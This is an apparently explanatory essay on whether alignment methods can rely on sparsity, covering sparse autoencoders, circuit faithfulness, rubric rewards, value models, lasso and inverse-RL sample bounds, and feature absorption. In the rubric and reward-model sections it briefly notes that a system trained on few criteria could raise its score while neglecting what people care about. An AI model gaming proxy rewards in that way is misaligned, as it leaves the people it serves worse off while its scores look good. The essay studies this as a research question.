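# The sparsity assumption in AI alignment: evidence for it, and what methods miss when it is false

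## What the sparsity assumption is and where alignment methods make it

The sparsity assumption is that only a few of the many factors that could matter do matter in any given case. Several methods in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want, depend on it. Researchers who try to read the internal state of a neural network assume that, at any moment, the network represents only a few of the properties it can represent. Others look for the parts of a network that produce a particular behaviour, and assume there are only a few. Developers who write a training target as a checklist assume that a few criteria are enough to describe a good answer, and some models of human values describe a person's values with a few numbers.

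Sparsity is appealing because it would make models easier to study. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model that researchers still use as a test bed, has 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Nobody can read that many numbers, but a person could work through a list of thirty items in an afternoon. This is a reason to hope for sparsity, but it isn't evidence that models are sparse. The word "sparsity" also refers to different claims that are easy to confuse.

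### Sparse in one basis, dense in another

A vector, meaning a list of numbers, is k-sparse if at most k of its entries are non-zero. The number of non-zero entries is called the vector's L0. For example, (0, 0, 5, 0, −2, 0) has an L0 of 2. A vector is sparse if its L0 is small relative to its total number of entries, and dense if its L0 is relatively large. Exact zeros are rare in measured data, so people usually also call a vector sparse if a few large entries account for nearly all of its magnitude.

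L0 is the natural measure of sparsity, but it is hard to optimise. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which nudges each number in whichever direction lowers an error score. Moving an entry from 0.50 to 0.49 doesn't change the number of non-zero entries, which is what L0 counts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the derivative of L0 is therefore zero almost everywhere, so it gives gradient descent no direction to move in. The usual substitute is L1, the sum of the absolute values. L1 falls by the same amount for each equal step an entry takes towards zero, however small the entry already is, so entries that contribute little to the fit end up at exactly zero. A penalty on squares doesn't do this, because its gradient shrinks along with the entry. However, L1 also shrinks the useful entries.

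Whether a vector is sparse depends on the axes used to describe it. If two neighbouring pixels each have brightness 3, the vector (3, 3) is dense because both entries are non-zero. The same pixels can be described with one axis for brightening together, (1, 1)/√2, and one for the contrast between them, (1, −1)/√2. On these axes the vector becomes (4.24, 0). Its length is unchanged, but its L0 drops from 2 to 1 and its L1 from 6 to 4.24. The same change of axes turns (3, 0), which is sparse in pixels, into the dense vector (2.12, 2.12).

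Such a set of units is called a basis. The units can be pixels, neurons, directions an algorithm has learned, or criteria on a form. A claim that something is sparse is incomplete without a stated basis.

### Low dimension and short description

A collection of vectors is low-dimensional, or low-rank, if its members vary along only a few independent directions. Neither sparsity nor low dimension implies the other. If 1,000 people each care about exactly one of 1,000 charitable causes, and no two people share a cause, every person's list of weights is as sparse as it can be, yet the group varies in 1,000 directions. If everyone instead spreads their concern over all 1,000 causes in the same fixed proportions, and people differ only in how much they care overall, the group varies along a single direction, but nobody's list is sparse.

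The two properties are related. If a collection lies in k dimensions, taking k directions that span it as axes gives a basis in which each member has at most k non-zero entries. The reverse does not hold, as the first group of donors shows.

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through an internal code. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds that illustrate the difference. The older kind uses a code much narrower than the input and works much like principal component analysis, the standard method for finding the few directions along which data vary most. A sparse autoencoder can have a code wider than the input, but only a few entries of the code can be non-zero at a time. The reasoning is that a whole body of text touches on a vast number of concepts, while any one sentence touches on very few.

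Description length, a third property, is the number of bits needed to specify an object. A million-entry vector that alternates between 1 and −1 is completely dense, but one short sentence specifies it. Conversely, a single entry in a sparse code might stand for "conduct that a court would find negligent", which has no short definition. Anyone who calls an explanation "simple" could mean any of the three properties.

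### From photographs to language models

The idea that learning should look for sparse codes comes from the study of vision. In 1996 Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, conjectured that a few descriptors from a large set are enough to represent any given natural image. They wrote an image patch as a weighted sum of basis functions and searched for the functions and weights that minimised an objective with two terms. The first term was the squared reconstruction error. The second was larger when activity was spread over many weights than when it was concentrated in a few, just as the L1 norm is larger for (3, 3) than for (4.24, 0).

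They trained 192 such functions on patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten photographs of the American northwest. Most of the functions became localised, oriented edges, much like the patterns that simple cells in the mammalian visual cortex respond to. Principal components of such patches instead spread across the whole patch.

Olshausen and Field also tested the method on artificial images whose basis they knew. They made each image in one set from a few bright pixels and each image in another from a few gratings, which are stripe patterns that cover the whole image and are therefore dense in pixels. The algorithm recovered pixels from the first set and gratings from the second, so it did not need to be given the right basis, at least for data that were sparse in some basis.

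In the same year, Tibshirani (1996) introduced a similar method in statistics. *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso* proposed fitting a linear model by least squares while keeping the sum of the absolute coefficients below a fixed bound. The bound tends to set some coefficients to exactly zero, so the method selects factors while estimating their coefficients. Statisticians came to call the use of such methods a "bet on sparsity". In 2021 Yun and colleagues applied sparse coding to the layers of a language model, and in 2023 two groups of interpretability researchers, who study the insides of neural networks, published work doing the same with sparse autoencoders.

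### Sparse dictionaries

When a network processes an input, each layer computes a list of numbers, called the layer's activation. Trying to interpret an activation one neuron at a time often fails. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

A possible explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features (properties of the input) than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated the effect in very small networks that had to store five features in two dimensions. The network kept the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three when the features were dense in the training data, but stored additional ones when they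 were sparse, which caused some interference.

Simple arithmetic shows why sparsity makes the difference. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) uses the example of three colours in two dimensions. We can place the three colours at directions 120 degrees apart, so that each overlaps each of the others by −½, and read them back as in the model of Elhage and colleagues, which replaces negative results with zero.

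- If only the first colour is present, the raw reading is (1, −½, −½). Removing the negatives gives (1, 0, 0), which is exactly right.
- If the first two are present, the raw reading is (½, ½, −1), and both come back at half strength.
- If all three are present, the reading is (0, 0, 0) and everything is lost.

Superposition in this sense is well established in toy networks. Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis for large language models, because neurons with several meanings can arise without superposition.

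If features do overlap like this, the way to find them is to look for a basis with more directions than neurons in which each activation is sparse. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does this. In the version that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained, an encoder turns the activation x into a list of non-negative coefficients c. The reconstruction x̂ is then the sum of learned directions f₁, f₂, and so on, each multiplied by its coefficient. The directions form the dictionary, and each entry in it is a latent. Training minimises

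L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 norm of the coefficients, a proxy for the number of active latents. Raising α makes the code sparser but the reconstruction worse. Every direction is also fixed at length 1, because otherwise the autoencoder could halve all the coefficients and double the length of every direction, which would halve the penalty without making the code any sparser. Later variants such as TopK drop the L1 term and keep only the K largest coefficients. Neither term of the loss depends on what a latent means or on what the network later does with the activation.

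The sparsity assumption is that each activation is close to a weighted sum of a few directions from a large fixed set, and that the learned dictionary matches that set. The activation itself need not be sparse in neurons. SAEs also make finer assumptions that differ by architecture. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that the standard SAE assumes a flat boundary can separate each concept from the rest, while the TopK version assumes every concept occupies the same number of dimensions. Language models can violate the TopK assumption by representing the days of the week in a two-dimensional plane and other concepts along a single direction.

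An SAE's output also takes many bits to describe, even though a person has only a few latents to look at for each token (a word or a piece of one). In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) trained SAEs with 12,288 latents on activations of 768 numbers, with an average of 32 latents active per token. Identifying which 32 are active takes about 317 bits, and recording how strongly each is active takes more. The dictionary holds another 9.4 million numbers.

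### Circuits

Circuit discovery looks for sparsity in the computation. It treats the network as a graph whose nodes are components and whose edges carry the output of one component to the input of another. *MechRL* (2026) describes the usual graph for GPT-2 Small, in which roughly 32,000 edges connect 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers. The attention heads move information between positions in the text, and the MLP layers transform it at each position. A circuit is a subset of these nodes and edges said to produce a given behaviour. Researchers choose how finely to divide the network, and a graph of individual neurons would look very different.

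The test of a circuit is ablation, which means replacing a component's output with something uninformative: zero, its average over a dataset, or its value on an altered input. A favourite behaviour is indirect object identification. John and Mary go to the store, Mary gives a drink to someone, and the model should continue with "John". The altered input swaps a name so that the answer changes. Researchers then ablate everything outside the proposed circuit and measure how far the model still prefers the right name. With m for that score, faithfulness is

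(m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

where "nothing" means that every component is ablated. If the full model scores 4, the empty one 0 and the circuit 3.4, faithfulness is 85%. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, pair it with a second measure, completeness, which ablates the circuit and keeps the rest. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so that nothing outside it can do the job. The sparsity assumption is that a circuit close to this ideal exists and is far smaller than the network.

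The size of a circuit depends heavily on the basis used to describe it. An MLP layer computes a wide set of neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each one separately, and then mixes them into an output. Arora and colleagues looked for circuits behind subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta, at both stages. Circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of entries of the mixed output. Their explanation is that the nonlinear function gives the individual neurons a special status (a "privileged basis"), whereas the axes of the mixed output are arbitrary. Someone who had looked only at the outputs would have concluded that the behaviour was fairly dense.

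A sparse representation also does not guarantee a small circuit. Elimadi gave GPT-2 Small further training in two ways, one ordinary and one adversarial, the latter on inputs with small perturbations chosen to do the most damage. On the John-and-Mary task, the adversarially trained model had fewer active SAE latents (1,196 against 1,612), but its circuits were not always smaller. It needed 1,000 edges to reach 70% faithfulness, while the ordinary model needed 512. At 85%, the two needed the same number. At 95%, the adversarially trained model needed 2,000 edges and the ordinary model needed 16,000, about half the graph. These figures come from a coarse grid of sizes, so the exact crossings are uncertain. Whether a behaviour looks sparse can therefore depend on how much faithfulness is required.

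### Rewards with few criteria

In reinforcement learning a system tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. Someone has to specify the reward, and one way is to list criteria, score a response on each, and add up the scores:

R(y) = w₁c₁(y) + w₂c₂(y) + … + wₖcₖ(y)

Here y is the response, each c is a criterion and each w is its weight. A rubric is a checklist of this kind. Suppose a rubric gives 0.6 for a correct answer, 0.3 for citing evidence and 0.1 for brevity. A response that meets all three criteria scores 1.0 even if it is insulting or leaks somebody's address.

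The formula assumes sparsity by giving zero weight to every property it leaves out. If people care about a thousand properties of a response, a three-item rubric is a thousand-entry weight vector with 997 zeros. Sparsity also depends on the basis, the set of properties to which the weights apply. A rubric with the single item "the response is good" is as sparse as a reward can be and leaves nothing out, but the grader must then decide what "good" means. Specifying that one criterion may take more bits than specifying fifty concrete ones. A reward model, a network trained on human comparisons to score responses, lists no criteria, so finding out how many it uses requires studying the model.

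The term has an older meaning in reinforcement learning, where a "sparse reward" is one that arrives rarely, such as a single point for winning at the end of a long chess game. How often a reward arrives is independent of how many criteria it uses. A video game that updates the score every second gives a frequent reward based on one criterion, while a grader who marks a finished essay against thirty items gives a rare reward based on many. Infrequent rewards are harder to learn from, whereas using too few criteria can make the reward the wrong one.

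### People as short lists of weights

A compact value model applies the same sum to a person. It describes each option by a few attributes and gives the person a weight for each attribute, so an option's value to that person is the weighted total. The probability of choosing A over B is commonly modeled as 1/(1 + e^−(value of A − value of B)), which rises with the difference in value. If a person puts a weight of 2 on safety and 1 on freedom, a policy that scores 1 for safety and 3 for freedom is worth 5 to them, and one that scores 2 for safety and 0 for freedom is worth 4. The model predicts that they will choose the first policy about 73% of the time.

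Such models can rest on either of two assumptions. The first is sparsity proper, where there are many things to care about and each person gives real weight to only a few, perhaps different ones. The second is low dimension, where people may care about everything but differ from one another along a few shared directions. The second assumption greatly reduces the amount of measurement needed. For 1,000 people and 500 survey questions, the full table has 500,000 entries, while a five-dimensional model needs 7,500 numbers, five for each person and five for each question. Each of the five dimensions can still involve all 500 questions, so finding five dimensions in a survey does not show that people care about only five things.

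### What the evidence has to settle

For each of these methods, the first question is whether what it assumes to be sparse is in fact sparse, and in which basis. An answer for neurons doesn't carry over to SAE latents, nor does an answer for survey dimensions carry over to the considerations that one person weighs.

Every one of these methods returns a short answer even if the thing it describes is not sparse. A TopK SAE with k set to 32 never uses more than 32 latents for a token, and a search for the 1,000 most important edges returns 1,000 edges. The effect also appears in Olshausen and Field's results. With random basis functions, before any learning, the penalty alone produced coefficients that bunched around zero, though much less sharply than after training.

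So a sparse output proves little about whether the sparsity assumption is true, and researchers need to examine what the output fails to account for. They can measure this as reconstruction error for an SAE, a gap in faithfulness for a circuit, and wrong predictions about held-out choices for a value model. The omission is harder to detect in a reward, because criteria that nobody listed don't enter the score, which can keep rising while performance on them gets worse.

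## Statistical theory: what assuming few factors saves and costs

When there are more unknowns than data, statisticians have an argument for assuming sparsity that does not require evidence that the truth is sparse. Suppose someone has 10,000 observations and a million coefficients to estimate. If only 1,000 coefficients are non-zero, the lasso, Tibshirani's L1-penalised regression, can do reasonably well, because there are ten observations for each non-zero coefficient. If all million are non-zero and their values follow a bell curve, the best method is ridge regression, which penalises squares and keeps every coefficient. But even ridge does badly in this case, because there is only one observation for every hundred coefficients.

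In 2001 Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman recommended using methods that do well on sparse problems, because no method does well on dense ones. They called this the "bet on sparsity". What counts as sparse depends on the amount of data and noise. For example, a problem with 1,000 non-zero coefficients is sparse if there are 10,000 observations, but far from sparse if there are only 100.

### What the bet pays in preference learning

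*Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (Yao, He and Gastpar, 2025) calculates how much sparsity reduces the data needed to train a reward model on people's choices between two responses. As in a compact value model, the reward is a weighted sum of features, and the rewards of the two responses determine the probability of each choice. Each response has d known features. The error is the squared mistake in the predicted reward difference, averaged over the n pairs that people compared.

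Earlier work had shown that if the weights can be dense, the smallest error any method can guarantee is of order d/n. Yao and colleagues proved that if at most k weights are non-zero, it falls to order (k/n) log(d/k). For 10,000 features, 20 non-zero weights and 50,000 comparisons:

- Without sparsity, the error is about 10,000/50,000 = 0.2.
- With sparsity, it is about (20/50,000) × ln(500) ≈ 0.0025.

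These figures omit constant factors, so the 80-fold difference is only a rough guide. If we take them at face value, reducing the error to 0.0025 without sparsity would require about 4 million comparisons.

The formula includes a logarithm because we don't know in advance which 20 features matter. There are about 4 × 10⁶¹ ways to choose 20 features from 10,000, so identifying the right set takes about 205 bits, and one comparison supplies at most one bit. This requirement is small compared with that of estimating 10,000 separate weights. The saving shrinks as more of the true weights are non-zero. With 1,000 non-zero weights, the formula gives 0.046, about four times better than 0.2, and the omitted constants could easily close that gap.

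The method that achieves the best rate has to try every possible set of k features, which would take far too much computation in this example. The lasso version is practical, and its error is of order (k/n) log d, or about 0.0037 in the example, if the features are not too close to being copies or combinations of one another. Without that condition, the guaranteed error bound rises to the square root of the same quantity, about 0.06. The condition may well fail for text, where features such as length and thoroughness tend to rise together.

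All of this assumes that the weights are sparse. Yao and colleagues motivate the assumption with the example of a phone buyer who considers price, camera and interface but ignores where the phone was made. That is plausible for phones, but only data on people's choices can show how many factors they use.

### When no coefficient is zero

In *Contribution to the discussion of "Statistical exploration of the manifold hypothesis"*, Gelman likens assuming sparsity to Pascal's wager, because if the truth is not sparse, you could not find it anyway. But he argues that in social science no coefficient is exactly zero. The underlying model is a continuous mix of effects, so there is no discrete set of true factors to recover, and failing to recover one is no loss. Chemistry is different, because a substance may consist of a few key compounds.

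In an earlier blog post, Gelman gave the example of surveys that ask people how many members of various groups they know. Older people know more older people, and women know more women. The age difference will differ between men and women, and the effect of distance will differ between New York and Los Angeles. With enough data, every one of these interactions would be non-zero.

Gelman argued that the effects in these problems take a continuous range of sizes, with no natural cutoff below which to treat them as zero. This was a reply to a reader who objected that everybody assumes some zeros, since every model leaves out countless variables, and that effects close to zero can be treated as zero. That would work if there were a few large effects and many tiny ones. Gelman still uses sparse models because they are quick to compute, easy to understand and often more stable. They have no special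 advantage in preventing overfitting, since a strong penalty that keeps every variable can do that too.

Another reader suggested that each person might respond to only a few inputs at a time, but to different inputs in different situations, so a model of everyone's behaviour would need many inputs. This possibility seems important for models of human values, because a developer who fitted one set of weights to the whole population would find a dense model even if every individual decision were sparse.

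Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri tested the sparsity assumption on six well-known datasets, as they describe in a VoxEU summary of their paper *Economic Predictions with Big Data: The Illusion of Sparsity*. The datasets cover US economic activity, growth across countries, the US equity premium, differences in stock returns, crime rates in US states, and court rulings on government seizure of property. Their model estimates what fraction of the predictors matter. It also shrinks the coefficients of the predictors it includes, because otherwise large models would overfit and automatically do worse than small ones.

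Only the crime data supported a clearly sparse model, in which one predictor appeared 65% of the time and the others rarely. For growth across countries and for the equity premium, the preferred model used every predictor. The data on US economic activity favoured models with about a quarter of the predictors but did not identify which ones, because many different selections predicted about equally well. When the economists used a prior that strongly favoured small models, clearer sparsity appeared in all six datasets, so someone who had started with that prior could have mistaken its effect for a finding about the data.

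### Good predictions from wrong coefficients

Bratsberg, Thoresen and Goeman (2025) explain in *Bad estimation, good prediction* how many different short lists of predictors can predict equally well in a dense world. With genetic data in mind, they model a few hidden factors, such as biological pathways, that drive both the outcome and thousands of measured predictors. Each predictor also carries some noise. The best linear prediction can then put some weight on every predictor, because each is a noisy reading of the same factors.

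Suppose, for example, that one hidden factor has variance 1, and that each of 1,000 predictors equals the factor plus independent noise of variance 1. The best linear estimate of the factor gives every predictor a weight of 1/1,001 and has an error variance of about 0.001. An estimate that uses only 30 of the predictors, each with a weight of 1/31, has an error variance of about 0.03, so it still captures 97% of the variation in the factor.

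The short list is a very poor estimate of the true coefficients. It has 970 zeros where the truth has none, and its other 30 entries are about 32 times too large. A list of 1,000 zeros would predict nothing, but its squared distance from the true coefficients would be about 30 times smaller. Any other 30 predictors would predict just as well as the ones on the short list, and the 1,000 contain 33 non-overlapping sets of 30.

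The lasso works with this kind of density because the absolute values of the coefficients have a small sum. In the example, the sum is just under 1 for both the full list and the short one. Bratsberg and colleagues proved that in their model this sum stays bounded however many predictors there are. In simulations with 100 observations, three hidden factors and up to 10,000 predictors, the lasso's prediction error fell as they added predictors, but its error in estimating the coefficients grew. With 100 observations the lasso can keep at most 100 predictors, so it could not recover most of the nonzero coefficients in the larger simulations.

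Their result requires the number of hidden factors to be small, so it applies to settings that are dense in the measured predictors but low-dimensional. If there are many hidden factors, their guarantee weakens, and they would not expect the lasso to suit the problem.

The same happens in real data. Bratsberg and colleagues cite a 2005 study by Ein-Dor and colleagues in which several different sets of 70 genes predicted breast cancer survival equally well in a single dataset. Bratsberg and colleagues also found separate gene sets with comparable accuracy in their own analysis of breast cancer data. A doctor who wants a prognosis can use any of these sets, and measuring a few genes is cheaper than measuring thousands. But a researcher who assumes the genes in one set cause the disease could spend years on drugs for the wrong targets. Similarly, if a reward model predicts people's choices from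 30 properties of a text, those properties may only be signs of what people care about, and a system could improve them without giving people more of what they care about.

Yao and colleagues' experiments on reward models do not settle whether the reward depends on few factors or many. They froze Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, and fitted a reward to the 2,048 numbers in its last hidden layer. On one dataset, the L1 penalty kept about 4.5% of the weights (roughly 92) with 800 comparisons and 7.5% (roughly 154) with 3,200. On a second dataset, the shares were 4.2% and 7.2%. Accuracy on new comparisons was at least 3% better than without the penalty.

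The improvement shows that the penalty is useful, but it is weaker evidence that the weights are sparse. The baseline dropped the L1 penalty without replacing it, and a ridge penalty might have helped as much. Brendan O'Connor, commenting on Gelman's post, said he had tried both penalties on several text problems and found that ridge often predicted better. The rising number of weights is also consistent with a dense model, because more small effects become detectable as data accumulate. Two sample sizes are too few to tell whether the number would level off.

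### Can anyone learn high-dimensional values?

*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues more broadly that alignment with human values is possible only because evolution shaped human motivation through a small number of narrow channels. According to the post, if behaviour depended on a reward with a thousand dimensions, inferring that reward from behaviour would take impractically many examples. This argument supports low dimension, not sparsity. The post expresses confidence in the direction of the argument but not in its numbers.

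The numbers come from a theorem about learning by watching an expert, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004). Abbeel and Ng use the example of highway driving, where a good driver trades off speed, distance from other cars and so on. They assume that the expert's reward at each step is a weighted sum of k known features, with unknown weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1. Their algorithm estimates how much of each feature the expert accumulates on average, then looks for behaviour that accumulates the same amounts. Behaviour that matches the expert on every feature earns the same reward, whatever the weights are.

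With m for the number of demonstrations, they proved that it is enough to have

m ≥ [2k / (ε(1 − γ))²] × ln(2k/δ)

ε is the acceptable shortfall in total reward, and δ is the acceptable probability of failure. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. A value of 0.9 corresponds to looking about ten steps ahead, and 0.99 to about a hundred. The post sets ε to 0.1 and δ to 0.05. With γ at 0.9, ten features require about 1.2 million demonstrations, and a thousand features require about 212 million. With γ at 0.99, a thousand features require about 21 billion, which the post concludes would be hopeless.

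However, the theorem shows only that 21 billion demonstrations are sufficient, not that they are necessary.

The choice of ε also inflates the figures. Abbeel and Ng cap the reward at 1 per step, so the largest possible total is 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for the shorter horizon and 100 for the longer one. The post's ε of 0.1 is therefore 1% of the maximum at the shorter horizon and 0.1% at the longer one, not the 10% tolerance the post describes. With a tolerance of 10% of the maximum, the same formula gives about 2.1 million demonstrations for a thousand features at either horizon.

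Most of the dependence on k comes from Abbeel and Ng's proof. Three years later, Syed and Schapire's *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* proved a guarantee for nearly the same problem without the factor k in front of the logarithm. Abbeel and Ng required the whole list of feature averages to be close to the expert's in Euclidean distance, which adds up the errors from all k features. But because the weights sum to at most 1, only the largest single error needs to be small. Each demonstration gives data on every feature, so extra features only slightly raise the chance that one of the averages is far off.

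| Sufficient number of demonstrations (δ = 0.05) | 10 features | 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| Abbeel and Ng, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 | 1.2 million | 212 million |
| Abbeel and Ng, γ = 0.99, ε = 0.1 | 120 million | 21 billion |
| Abbeel and Ng, shortfall of 10% of the maximum | 12,000 | 2.1 million |
| Syed and Schapire, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 | 1.1 million | 1.9 million |

The last row assumes that the algorithm's other approximation errors are negligible. In that row, going from ten features to a thousand multiplies the number by less than two, instead of by 177. Syed and Schapire believe their count also applies to Abbeel and Ng's own algorithm, and cite a personal communication from Abbeel. The limit on the total weight matters more than the number of features, as with the lasso in a dense world.

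Neither theorem fully covers learning values, because both assume that someone has already written down the features and can measure them, which may be the hardest part for human values. Abbeel and Ng also point out that their algorithm may never recover the expert's reward function. It guarantees only performance close to the expert's on the observed task, and a different reward that favours similar driving could produce that.

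An argument that high-dimensional values cannot feasibly be learned would need a lower bound, meaning a proof that every method fails with too few examples. *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2021) proves a bound of order n log n for inferring rewards in problems with finitely many states and actions, where n is the number of states. The bound does not show how the number of examples needed depends on the number of dimensions in the reward.

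The d/n rate for comparisons is better support for the post. It is a true lower bound, so without sparsity or some other restriction, the number of comparisons has to grow in proportion to the number of dimensions. Leaving out constants, an error of 0.01 takes about 1,000 comparisons for ten dimensions and 100,000 for a thousand. One of the public datasets that Yao and colleagues used already has 76,300 comparisons, so this calculation does not make a thousand dimensions look impossible.

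Description length may be a better thing to count than dimension. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) gives a method that needs a number of examples proportional to the logarithm of the number of candidate reward functions. In base 2, that logarithm is the number of bits needed to pick out one candidate. A thousand weights stored at eight bits each take 8,000 bits, and ten such weights take 80. But if one of 1,024 known rules sets all thousand weights, ten bits are enough. The method, which the paper likens to Syed and Schapire's, saves examples but not necessarily computation, because a naive version has to go through every candidate, and 80 bits allow about 10²⁴ of them.

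Commenters on *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* drew the same distinction while debating whether single directions for misbehaviour in language models show that values are simple. One said that a model may have one direction for "elephant", but nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending a single number. Another objection was that even if people evolved simple reward circuits, the values they end up with also depend on a lifetime of experience, which takes a very long description.

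The post also proposes a test that does not depend on Abbeel and Ng's formula. If human values have about ten dimensions, predictions of people's answers to value questions should improve quickly over the first 150 or so pairwise comparisons and slowly after that.

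## Recovery theory: when a sparse dictionary can find a network's features

Abbeel and Ng, and Yao and colleagues, took their features as given. An SAE has to learn its features from the activations, and the directions it learns may not be the ones the network uses.

### Telling overlapping directions apart

If the three colours stored in two dimensions can mix freely, we can't tell from an activation which mixture produced it. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* gives the example of a dark red (red at ⅓, green and blue at 0) and a salmon (red at 1, green and blue at ⅔). Both produce the activation (⅓, 0). The three directions sum to zero, so adding equal amounts of all three colours doesn't change the activation. But if at most two colours can be present, salmon is impossible and every activation corresponds to exactly one mixture.

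This is a small case of compressed sensing, the branch of signal processing that recovers sparse signals from few measurements. Elhage and colleagues cite its main result, that recovering k active features out of n takes on the order of k log(n/k) dimensions. For 50 active features out of a million, that is about 500 dimensions, ignoring a constant factor.

Compressed sensing algorithms can search for the combination of features that best explains an activation, but an SAE's encoder usually makes a single pass, in which it measures the activation along each direction, adds a bias and sets negative results to zero. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* works out how many active features this method can handle when each feature is either fully on or off. In d dimensions, well-spread directions overlap by roughly 1/√d. With k features active, the overlaps can add up to k/√d in the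 worst case, so the method only works reliably for k up to about √d. If the active features are chosen at random, the positive and negative overlaps mostly cancel, and the limit rises to order d/log n, where n is the total number of features. With 4,096 dimensions and a million features, the two limits are about 64 and 300, again ignoring constants.

### Learning the dictionary as well

*From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) points out that compressed sensing assumes we already know the directions, which is unrealistic for a neural network. Hillar and Sommer (2011) proved in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* that the data can determine the directions too. They assume that no two k-sparse codes produce the same activation, and that the data include enough examples of every combination of k features. Under these assumptions, any dictionary that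 reproduces all the data exactly with k-sparse codes must be the true one, apart from the order and scaling of its entries.

They showed that k + 1 random examples of each combination are enough. For 1,000 features with three active at a time, that comes to about 665 million examples. For an SAE with 12,288 latents and 32 active, there are about 10⁹⁵ combinations, so no dataset could contain them all. These counts are sufficient but not necessary, so far fewer examples may be enough in practice. A bigger difficulty is that some combinations, such as those that include "dog" but not "animal", never occur, however much text we collect.

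### Shrinking and vanishing features

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, studies recovery by SAEs directly. In its model, a network stores n features in fewer than n dimensions, and each feature is absent with probability S, independently of the others. The SAE uses the same weights in its encoder and decoder ("tied" weights) and has no bias or L1 penalty.

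They proved that if the overlapping directions form opposite pairs or polygons, the true dictionary minimises the SAE's loss. But an SAE with the true dictionary can still output the wrong feature strengths. In one of their examples, the first feature has a dimension to itself, while the second and third point in opposite directions along the other dimension. The three features have strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The opposite pair mostly cancels, which leaves an activation of (0.5, 0.2), and the SAE outputs strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The second feature, which is actually the strongest, appears weaker than the first, and the third appears to be absent.

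The SAE's loss in this example is zero because the reported strengths reproduce the activation exactly, but the squared error in the strengths is 1.28. No other method could do better from this activation alone, since strengths of 1.0 and 0.8 produce the same activation as strengths of 0.2 and 0.

Full recovery is possible when the features are extremely sparse. Cui and colleagues proved that as S approaches 1, the true dictionary is optimal and the SAE recovers every feature correctly, provided that no two feature directions have a positive overlap. This solution is unique if there are as many latents as features. Recovery works because at most one feature is present at a time when features are this sparse, as in the earlier example where only one of the three colours was present.

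Both conditions are strict. If 10,000 features are each present on one token in a million, two or more are present together on only about 0.005% of tokens. An SAE that uses 32 of its 12,288 latents per token is sparse in the ordinary sense, but it describes a network in which dozens of features are present at once. The condition on overlaps also limits the number of features, because at most 2d directions in d dimensions can avoid positive overlaps. For GPT-2 Small, whose activations have 768 dimensions, the proof covers at most 1,536 features.

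The theorem gives a sufficient condition, so it doesn't show that recovery fails when the condition isn't met. For example, two features at right angles can be present together without harming recovery. Cui and colleagues also ran an experiment with 200 features in 20 dimensions, which is more than the theorem allows. Each latent responded to fewer true features as the features became sparser, so sparsity seems to help even in cases the theorem doesn't cover.

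A low loss is even weaker evidence of recovery when the encoder and decoder have separate weights, as in most SAEs. In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) showed that some solutions reach zero reconstruction loss without recovering any true feature. For example, if two features at right angles have strengths p and q, one latent could equal 2p + q and another p + 2q. A suitable decoder would recover the activation perfectly, although both latents mix the two features. A sparsity penalty would discourage this solution, because either feature alone activates both latents, but the penalty creates a different problem.

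### Feature absorption

Suppose a network has one direction for "animal" and another for "dog", at right angles and each of length 1. The activation is the sum of both directions on tokens about dogs, which are 5% of all tokens, and the animal direction alone on tokens about other animals, which are 20%.

We would like a dictionary with an "animal" latent and a "dog" latent that are both active on dogs. In an alternative dictionary, the "dog" latent adds both the animal and dog directions to the reconstruction, and the encoder of the "animal" latent is the animal direction minus the dog direction. On a dog, the "animal" latent's activation is then 1 − 1 = 0, and the "dog" latent supplies both directions. On a cat, the "animal" latent works as before. Both dictionaries give a perfect reconstruction.

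| Token | Share of tokens | Active latents, true dictionary | Active latents, alternative dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 5% | 2 | 1 |
| Other animal | 20% | 1 | 1 |
| No animal | 75% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.30 | 0.25 |

The alternative uses fewer latents for the same reconstruction, so a sparsity penalty favours it. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this effect feature absorption and proved that it lowers the L1 penalty. Their proof lets the decoder directions have any length. If every direction must have length 1, the "dog" latent needs an activation of √2 ≈ 1.41 to write both directions, which is still less than the true dictionary's total of 2.

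The true features in this example are linear and do not overlap, so the example involves no superposition. Greater sparsity wouldn't help, because if all animals were a thousand times rarer, both averages would fall a thousandfold and the alternative's would still be one sixth lower. Cui and colleagues' theorems don't conflict with this, because they assume independent features, and "dog" is not independent of "animal".

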